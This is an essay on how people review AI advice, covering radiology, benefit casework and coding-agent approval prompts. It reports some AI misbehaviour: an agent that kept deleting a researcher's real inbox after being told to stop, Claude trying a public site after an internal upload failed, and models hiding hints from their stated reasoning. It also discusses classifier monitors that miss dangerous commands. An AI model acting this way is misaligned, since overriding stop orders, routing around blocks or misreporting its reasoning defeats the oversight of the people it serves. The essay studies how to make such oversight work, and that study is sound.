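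It could still be reasonable to keep the software even if it deskills doctors. In an earlier randomised trial with 685 patients, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas overall while its doctors become less able to notice the ones the software misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the software fails and how often the doctors have to work without it.

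Trainees face a different problem because they have no established skill to lose. Juniors who rely on AI before learning to reason through a case themselves may never develop that skill, which Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling." The advanced residents who resisted the misleading risk estimates had presumably learned to read breast images largely on their own. A resident who has seen the software's boxes since her first day may not develop the same resistance. A before-and-after comparison like the one in Poland could not detect this, because she has no performance from before the AI to compare.

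## Arranging the order, time and workload of review

A hospital decides whether a junior radiologist sees the boxes the AI software draws on a scan before or after she has read it, how many scans she gets in a session, and whom she can call when she disagrees with the software. It can change these arrangements faster than she can gain experience. The order of work also affects deskilling, because a radiologist who reads each scan before the boxes appear keeps practising reading scans unaided.

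### Three orders of work

The simplest arrangement is to show the advice when the reviewer opens the case. The hospital can instead hide it until she has recorded her own reading, or show it only when it differs from her reading or she asks for it.

| Order of work | What she knows when she decides | Time | Errors it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The scan and the advice, but not what she would have thought alone | Least, since she can accept with one click | Wrong boxes that she accepts, and tumours outside the boxes |
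| Reviewer first, AI afterwards | Her own reading, then the advice | A full reading and a comparison for every case | Mistakes of her own that she defends against good advice, and wrong advice that talks her out of a correct reading |
| AI only on disagreement or request | Her own reading, and the advice in some cases | A full reading for every case and a comparison for a few | Mistakes that she and the AI share, or that she is too confident to ask about |

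Suppose she needs one minute to read a scan unaided and half a minute to compare her reading with the boxes. A hundred scans take 150 minutes if she compares every one, and 105 if she sees the advice only for the ten on which she and the software disagree. If she saw the AI's advice first, she could finish much sooner, but partly because nothing would require her to read the whole scan.

The main argument against showing a reviewer the AI's advice first is that she may anchor on it. To prevent this, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that each reviewer record her own view before seeing the advice, which also leaves evidence for later audits. But she may then anchor on her own view, as some of the physicians who dismissed GPT-4's correct diagnoses may have done.

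Showing the AI's advice only when it disagrees with the reviewer saves time, but it can't catch mistakes they share. In the Madrid study, family doctors often reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis even when they couldn't see its list. A display that appeared only on disagreement would have stayed blank in those cases. A doctor who knew the rule would also have taken the blank screen as agreement, which would have falsely confirmed her diagnosis. Showing advice on request avoids this false confirmation, but a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

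When a reviewer can do the task unaided and her job is to catch errors, the best default seems to be for her to reach her own answer before seeing the AI's, even though this takes extra minutes. This isn't always possible. No doctor can work out a sepsis score in her head, and an engineer who has handed a task to a coding agent has no version of his own to compare with the agent's. He can still commit to something smaller, such as a list of the files the task should change, before he looks at the agent's proposal.

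### Making people think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, automatic judgement. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from medicine and aviation, where it took the form of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

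*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs that controlled when people saw an AI's advice. Its 199 online participants had to make meals lower in carbohydrate by swapping one ingredient. The AI was simulated and sometimes wrong. One design showed its suggestion only if participants clicked for it, another showed it after a delay, and the third showed it only after they had made a choice, which they could then change. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, or had no AI.

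People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than with the explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. This fits an analysis of more than 100 studies, described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A hospital that lets its radiologists vote for the screen they like best may therefore choose the one that protects patients least. The reduction in over-reliance was larger, on average, for participants who enjoy effortful thinking.

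Later tests have been less encouraging. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested giving people only part of an explanation so they would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that showing the complete solution worked even better. Anyone can check a complete path by adding up its steps, so hiding part of it removes evidence as well as forcing thought.

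*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. One possible reason is that thinking harder about a patient's future may not turn up anything new, whereas someone thinking harder about a meal can work out which ingredient to swap. If so, forcing works only when the reviewer has evidence to think about. Forcing may even do harm. *Who Does What?* refers to work in which it made automation bias worse, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A pause on every case is another interruption to click through, as doctors do with most drug alerts, so it makes sense to pause only when a second look could change the decision.

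### A budget for time

None of this helps if reviewers don't have time to do it. Suppose a caseworker receives 120 recommendations to refuse a benefit in a four-hour session, which gives her two minutes for each. A real check requires her to open the file, read the applicant's letters and compare them with the stated reason. If that takes six minutes, she can check only 40 recommendations, however conscientious she is, and the other 80 will go out unchecked.

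Suppose a caseworker has 120 AI recommendations to review and four hours, enough to check 40 fully. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are six errors. Assuming that a full check always reveals an error, she will find two on average if she picks 40 files at random. If someone can identify the 40 riskiest files and these contain four of the errors, she will find all four by checking those instead. To be sure of finding all six, the agency needs 12 hours of checking, or three caseworkers instead of one. It can pay for the extra caseworkers, send her fewer cases, or accept that some wrong refusals will get through. Recording 120 reviews would be dishonest if she had fully checked only 40. If managers leave the choice to her, she may spend two minutes on every file and complete no full checks.

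In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's known weaknesses, concentrated on borderline grades, or chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Letting tired reviewers choose what to check may therefore leave errors unnoticed, because the enjoyable cases are not necessarily the risky ones. The workshops collected participants' experiences and did not test which approach found the most errors.

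The Cigna case shows how far the time allowed for review can fall short. If ProPublica's figures are right, the insurer's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months, or 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. Even two minutes per claim would have required 10,000 hours, roughly the work of 30 full-time doctors over the same period. Telling the existing doctors to take more care could not have made up the difference.

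Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the complaint, if true, could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked or how many seconds a review must last.

Even a reviewer who is allotted enough time may not review well if she is exhausted. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and shared shifts for long or high-stakes tasks. They point out that these measures keep working as the reviewer's judgement declines, whereas a warning on the screen depends on her noticing it. They argue from earlier research and give no figure for how long a session should be.

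### Why approving every step becomes a habit

People who supervise AI agents run out of time sooner because the agents repeatedly stop for approval. A coding agent may need permission to run a command, change a file or use the internet. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, estimates in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

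Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most of these commands are probably safe, and a careful person would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, which suggests they read plans more closely, although they may also reject some as a matter of taste.

An experiment by Anthropic is more informative. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit would produce this decline, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. The testers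 had nothing of their own at stake, so developers may take more care at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

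Many developers who carefully review the code that AI agents write still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Code review can miss the harm these actions cause, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

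Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so it can't show what caused the difference.

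Part of the problem is that approval requests can leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. A diff gives reviewers something definite to check because it shows line by line what changed. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions.

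### Asking only where it matters

If reviewers stop reading because they get too many requests, one remedy is to send fewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a method in which fixed rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The rules block some dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides only the rest.

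*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets its agents read logs and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They must ask before they submit a job or write anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without the limit on writing, an agent might edit its own settings to remove the need to ask. Scientists can easily understand this boundary, and they don't have to judge hundreds of edits that they could reverse.

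Letting users tick "always allow" is a cruder remedy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls it the most common strategy in production and the worst for long-term security, since each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may have been tired.

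Anthropic went further and replaced most approval requests with an automated classifier. It introduced this "auto mode" as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for many subscribers in August. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The human testers blocked six of the commands it let through, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

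The evidence so far doesn't show that people judge each request more strictly when they receive fewer of them. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who ruled on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others saw only ten actions, chosen by a model and including all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven.

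A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about fatigue. Participants finished the whole day in about two minutes, which is too short for much of a habit to form. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since 88% of those who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. Even so, selective requests clearly reduce interruptions, though it is not yet established that they improve people's judgement of each request. Better judgement probably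 depends, as in a clinic, on evidence that the person can check and time to check it.

### Who chooses what the reviewer sees

Selective review also lets whoever selects the cases control what the reviewer sees. If the classifier passes a dangerous command, the developer never sees a request to approve it, just as the radiologist never sees a box around a tumour that the software missed. In Anthropic's test, the classifier passed 11% of the dangerous commands. Yan built a classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences and found that a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

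The maker also influences how a request looks to the reviewer. Lumbroso notes that a second model increasingly vets requests or summarises the justification for the human operator. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which developers train systems on users' approvals, and the systems come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. They describe this as a risk, not an observed effect.

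Defenders of selective review can reply that it should be compared with a tired person who catches 13.6%, rather than an attentive one who catches everything. Anthropic also cites real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Outside testing is more persuasive. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on cases designed to defeat it, some of which Anthropic never saw. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

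These results address the objection that the filter works badly, but not the objection that its maker decides what counts as important. An organisation can keep part of that decision by listing the actions that a person must always review. Anthropic itself still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The organisation can also check files that the filter does not flag. The caseworker with time for 40 files could take 30 that the software rates as risky and ten at random from the other 90. If three wrong refusals remain among those 90, her random checks will find one about every three sessions. These checks prevent few errors, but they help the agency learn whether the filter is missing wrong refusals, which it could not learn from the risky files alone.

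### Power to refuse, refer and stop

A reviewer who finds an error also has to be able to act on it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Because an agent can fail to follow instructions, a dependable stop has to work from outside the agent, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox.

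A refusal should also cover everything the reviewer means to rule out. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. A person who refuses one route may need to rule out the goal as well. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach.

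Reviewers who are unsure need a choice other than yes or no. In breast-screening services that use two readers, a third reader or a group can already settle disagreements. A radiologist who disagrees with the software could use the same route if the third reader or group has time. If five cases in a session need ten minutes each, the hospital must schedule 50 minutes for them. Organisations also need to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A benefit can continue and a command can be held until someone does, but a suspected stroke is too urgent to wait, so staff should treat the alert as real until a doctor has looked.

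Protecting reviewers who refuse to follow AI advice starts with ordinary management. Mitchell and colleagues would keep review away from anyone who gains from an approval, and drop output targets that penalize scrutiny. The endocrinologist's extra paperwork for skipping a biopsy is a smaller penalty of the same kind, and her hospital could remove it by requiring an equally short reason for either decision. The law adds only a little protection. EU whistleblower rules cover workers who report breaches of the AI Act, but a radiologist who clears a scan against the software's advice is not reporting a breach, so her protection depends mainly on her employer.

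Stopping the whole system is a separate decision, because one wrong box doesn't justify switching off software that helps other patients. A hospital might let any radiologist turn off the software in her own session immediately and name one person on each shift who can suspend it for everyone. It can also set a trigger beforehand, so that a stop doesn't depend on whether a junior doctor dares to call for one. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the agent goes back to asking a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

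## Giving the reviewer reasons that help to catch errors

A radiologist with enough time and real power to refuse still has to work out which of the software's boxes around suspected tumours are wrong. An explanation helps her only if it makes wrong boxes easier to distinguish from right ones. Suppose the software adds the words "irregular edges, typical of cancer" to every box. Radiologists will probably accept more boxes, around tumours and scars alike, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

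Experiments often find this pattern. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, cites earlier work in which explanations tended to make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues, and Fok and Weld in *In Search of Verifiability*, explained this difference in 2023 by the effort of checking advice, which a reviewer weighs against what she expects to gain. If an explanation makes checking much easier, she checks more often and catches more errors. If the explanation is as hard to check as the case itself, she will probably ignore it or take it on trust.

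If the radiologist needs two minutes to find the pathology report for each box, and 5% of the boxes are wrong, she spends 40 minutes for each error she finds. A link that opens the report in 15 seconds would reduce that to five minutes. A paragraph about why the patch looks malignant would not shorten the 40 minutes and would give her more to read.

Fok and Weld conclude that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that in many tasks they don't. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, supports this. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. The paper also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues as finding that explanations help when they show where and why the AI might fail.

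The account depends on a reviewer recognising an error when she checks, which is less certain when the explanation itself is accurate.

### Accurate details that support a wrong answer

The software might describe the scar as "a patch with irregular edges that was not there in 2024". Both details would be true even if the software's advice about the scar were wrong. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) therefore rated the accuracy of an explanation's details separately from the accuracy of the advice. The table lists the names they gave to the four combinations.

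| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Details mostly accurate** | Convincing: the reviewer accepts good advice more readily | Misleading: true details make a wrong answer look sound |
| **Details mostly inaccurate** | Confusing: she may reject good advice because the reasons are poor | Revealing: the poor reasons expose the error |

In one experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays. All had been trained to read them, but none was a specialist radiologist. The AI suggested one finding for each image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map that coloured the areas the suggestion was based on, or with both.

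Averaged over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only written explanations scored 7.3 percentage points lower than those who saw both text and heat map, and 6.2 points lower than those who saw only the heat map. When the advice was wrong but the written details were comparatively accurate, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation.

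The combination of text and heat map did best when good advice came with a convincing explanation and bad advice came with a poor one that could reveal the error. In those cases it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the advice alone. This may be because the text and heat map can contradict each other. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung and the heat map colours the right shoulder, the reader can see that something is wrong without knowing what the patient has.

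Participants liked the written explanations best. They also judged the heat-map system to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate by design. As with the forcing designs, what people prefer is a poor predictor of what helps reviewers catch errors.

The text came from a small model trained on radiology reports and was far less fluent than what current systems write. More fluent text could mislead doctors even more, but it could also give them more to check.

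### Citations and false support

A citation should be a good explanation, because the reviewer can read the source herself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do with citations. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts for relevant passages and has a language model answer from them.

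The study involved 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience since residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The cases in which CORA and the physician disagreed are more informative than the average improvement.

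| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right, physician wrong at first** | She adopted the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | She adopted it in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **CORA wrong, physician right at first** | She gave up her right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) | She gave it up in 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But by these figures, CORA got about 24 questions wrong, and about 11 of those wrong answers seemed to have support. A physician who treated a supporting citation as proof would have missed nearly half of CORA's errors.

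A passage can discuss the relevant disease and drug without establishing the answer. Suppose a question asks how to treat rosacea, a skin condition, in a pregnant woman. A guideline passage that recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for rosacea seems to support "doxycycline", although doctors generally avoid that drug in pregnancy. The citation is real and the passage is accurate, so the physician has to notice that the passage doesn't address pregnancy.

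The result is a strong warning, but its most worrying figure is imprecise because it comes from only 23 decisions, with an uncertainty range of about 47% to 83%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the apparent support at random. A physician who already doubted her first answer may have read the passages more generously, so her doubt could explain both the rating and the change of mind. No group saw CORA's answers without citations or made a second attempt without CORA, so the study can't show how much of the 12-point gain came from the citations.

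CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older model that Chanda and colleagues chose partly because a clinic could run it on its own computers. With the stronger GPT-5, CORA answered 93% of the benchmark questions correctly. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but nobody has shown that their remaining mistakes would come with less convincing citations.

Chanda and colleagues want tests of systems that warn the reader when the search found little and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. They also suggest an explicit check before a physician revises her answer. Their proposed next experiment would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match their subject. This would separate the effect of a citation from the doubts a physician already had.

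### What expertise changes

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of lay people and doctors, used pictures of skin to compare four displays: the AI's prediction and confidence alone, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, and an explanation written by a language model. The study first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026.

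In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin spots were melanoma or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. When the AI was right, seeing its prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and seeing a written explanation as well raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and adding a written explanation lowered it by 21.1.

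The written explanations therefore added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away a further 6.5 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right ten times out of twelve, the net gain was about 3 points, and a hospital that looked only at this average would have considered the explanations a success. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

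The text misled people, for example, when the AI called a harmless mole melanoma and explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. This sounded like a finding because doctors do look for asymmetry in a melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular. A person who has seen few moles can't tell how much asymmetry is normal. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the published study, Zewe writes that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

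The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. With the AI's help, the share of correct first diagnoses rose by about 21 percentage points, from only 11.5%. The prediction alone raised it by 25.8 points and written explanations by 17.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI. This matters because doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague about those cases.

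Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and conclude that the physicians resisted it. This is hard to judge because nearly nine in ten first diagnoses were already wrong, which left accuracy little room to fall. A physician who switched from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer would have followed bad advice without lowering her score. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, since more of the students than the physicians were right only when the AI was right.

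Xu gives a convincing reason for the difference between experts and beginners. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, his department's account of the study, quotes him as saying that an expert can evaluate an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence. The radiologist has seen hundreds of scars and can judge whether the edges of this one are unusual, but a patient who reads the same words learns only that the edges are bad.

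But the physicians in the CORA study were also experienced, and they had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. They may have been more vulnerable because a textbook passage can contain something they didn't know. A dermatologist can check a remark about a mole's shape by looking at the mole, but a physician can't check an unfamiliar guideline from memory, and Chanda and colleagues had asked the physicians not to look anything up.

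When physicians in the skin study saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. A hospital that wants to show written explanations therefore has another reason to let doctors diagnose first.

### What the task changes

Explanations can help people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone saw a language model's answers, which were right for six of the ten questions. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the model's probability for each option.

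| What people saw with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The model's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 60%, and only the group given the model's own explanations scored higher. That group was also much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, who were taking a test rather than deciding about a patient.

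The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out which pattern of shapes came next. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation in words or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. After the explanation, it was 48.8%, but their confidence had increased. In another experiment, with 100 people, those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, although this difference could be due to chance.

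Differences in how hard the explanations are to check can account for the contrast. All the evidence for a logic question is on the page. If an explanation claims that some committee members must smoke because all of them are doctors and some doctors smoke, a careful reader can find the bad step in a few seconds. To check a sentence about a pattern of shapes, the reader has to go back to the picture and redo most of the puzzle. Different AI models wrote the explanations in the two tasks, so differences in writing quality may also have contributed.

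Diagnosis lies somewhere between these tasks. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. A control group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

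Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis. However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%) or a list whose first item counted as its answer (65%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

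The step-by-step reasoning also did little to help radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when the AI gave its reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when it gave only a diagnosis. Most of the reasoning's apparent benefit came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often.

The lists did worst. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list adopted it between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. These percentages are rough because they come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each version. They still raise a doubt about the FDA's preference for software that offers several options, since a list may narrow what the doctor considers even though it leaves the choice to her.

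### What the AI should disclose

The explanations that helped most gave people something to check that would look different if the advice were wrong. Four kinds of information are likely to provide this: how uncertain the advice is, what evidence counts against it, what the AI did not examine, and where the AI had little testing.

A confidence figure is useful only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the advice is right, so that 80% of the cases marked "80%" are correct. Language models' ratings of their own confidence are often poorly calibrated. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in each diagnosis out of five. Their averages were between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings were nearly the same whether dermatologists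 had found a case easy or hard. A clinic that sent only the low-confidence cases to a doctor would leave many of the difficult ones unreviewed.

Older models did no better on children's wrist X-rays. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 out of 100 for more than 99% of the images, right or wrong. GPT-4o's confidence figures were on average slightly higher when it was wrong. A hospital should therefore not display a confidence figure that a model generates for its own answer. It can instead calculate one from test cases by counting how often the software was right when its score fell in a given range.

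Even a sound confidence figure is of limited help in catching errors. *PaperTrail* cites experiments in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance, but also one in which they often took extra time and didn't reliably help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A radiologist who sees "80%" knows to be careful with this box, but doesn't know where to look for a mistake.

A radiologist who sees evidence against the advice knows where to look for an error. If the patch changes shape between two views of the breast, as scars often do, the software should show this even when it recommends a recall. Xu and colleagues propose showing conflicting features when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. None of these experiments tested such a display, so the case for it rests on the expectation that it would direct radiologists to possible errors. It would stop working if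 the software attached a routine objection to every box, because radiologists would soon learn to skip the objections.

The software should also list what it did not examine, such as pathology reports, so that the radiologist doesn't assume it has allowed for the scar. A coding agent that asks to run a script should state whether it has read the script and which tests it has not run. A system like CORA should state that its search found no passage about pregnancy.

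When a limit of the software's testing applies to a case, it should appear beside the advice. The manual may explain that few women in the tests had had a biopsy, but the radiologist won't remember this by the fortieth scan, and will soon stop noticing a caution that appears on every scan. The software could show the caution only when the woman's record mentions a biopsy or, if it can't read the record, when the patch looks like a possible scar.

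A language model shouldn't write all of this, because it may describe a comparison of two scans when it received only one. The list of inputs can come from the system's logs, and the test results from the people who ran the tests. The model then has to supply only the findings for and against its advice, which the radiologist can compare with the image.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

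An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Copenhagen, 2026), Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goals.

A faithful explanation of a model's output can look less plausible than an unfaithful one. For example, one classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A heat map that highlighted the snow would look absurd, but it would be faithful and would expose the flaw. A sentence about the wolf's long muzzle would sound plausible and reassure reviewers, even though the classifier was relying on the snow.

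Some explanations can't be faithful because of the way developers produce them. In the skin study, one model classified the image, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the result. Those reasons did not describe how the classifier had reached its answer. When the classifier wrongly called a mole melanoma, GPT-4V wrote reasons supporting that diagnosis.

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can still leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for this by slipping a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in about 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may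 do better or worse. Researchers are also still examining the tests themselves, and part of Sun's thesis is about how far they can trust existing measures of faithfulness.

An explanation that describes the patient has to be true and easy to check, but it doesn't have to reflect how the software reached its advice. A radiologist who reads "Fine lines radiate from the edge of the patch" can look for the lines, and they are evidence whether or not the software used them. An explanation that describes the software has to be faithful to what the software did. A radiologist who reads "The software compared this scan with the one from 2024" can't check that by looking at the breast, and if it is false she may skip a comparison that nobody has made.

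### Informing and persuading

An explanation informs a reviewer if it helps her tell right advice from wrong, and persuades her if it makes her more likely to accept the advice either way. The law-school explanations mostly informed people, who accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. The written explanations in the skin study mostly persuaded lay people. A fluent sentence with a medical term in it can persuade even if its writer only wanted to be clear.

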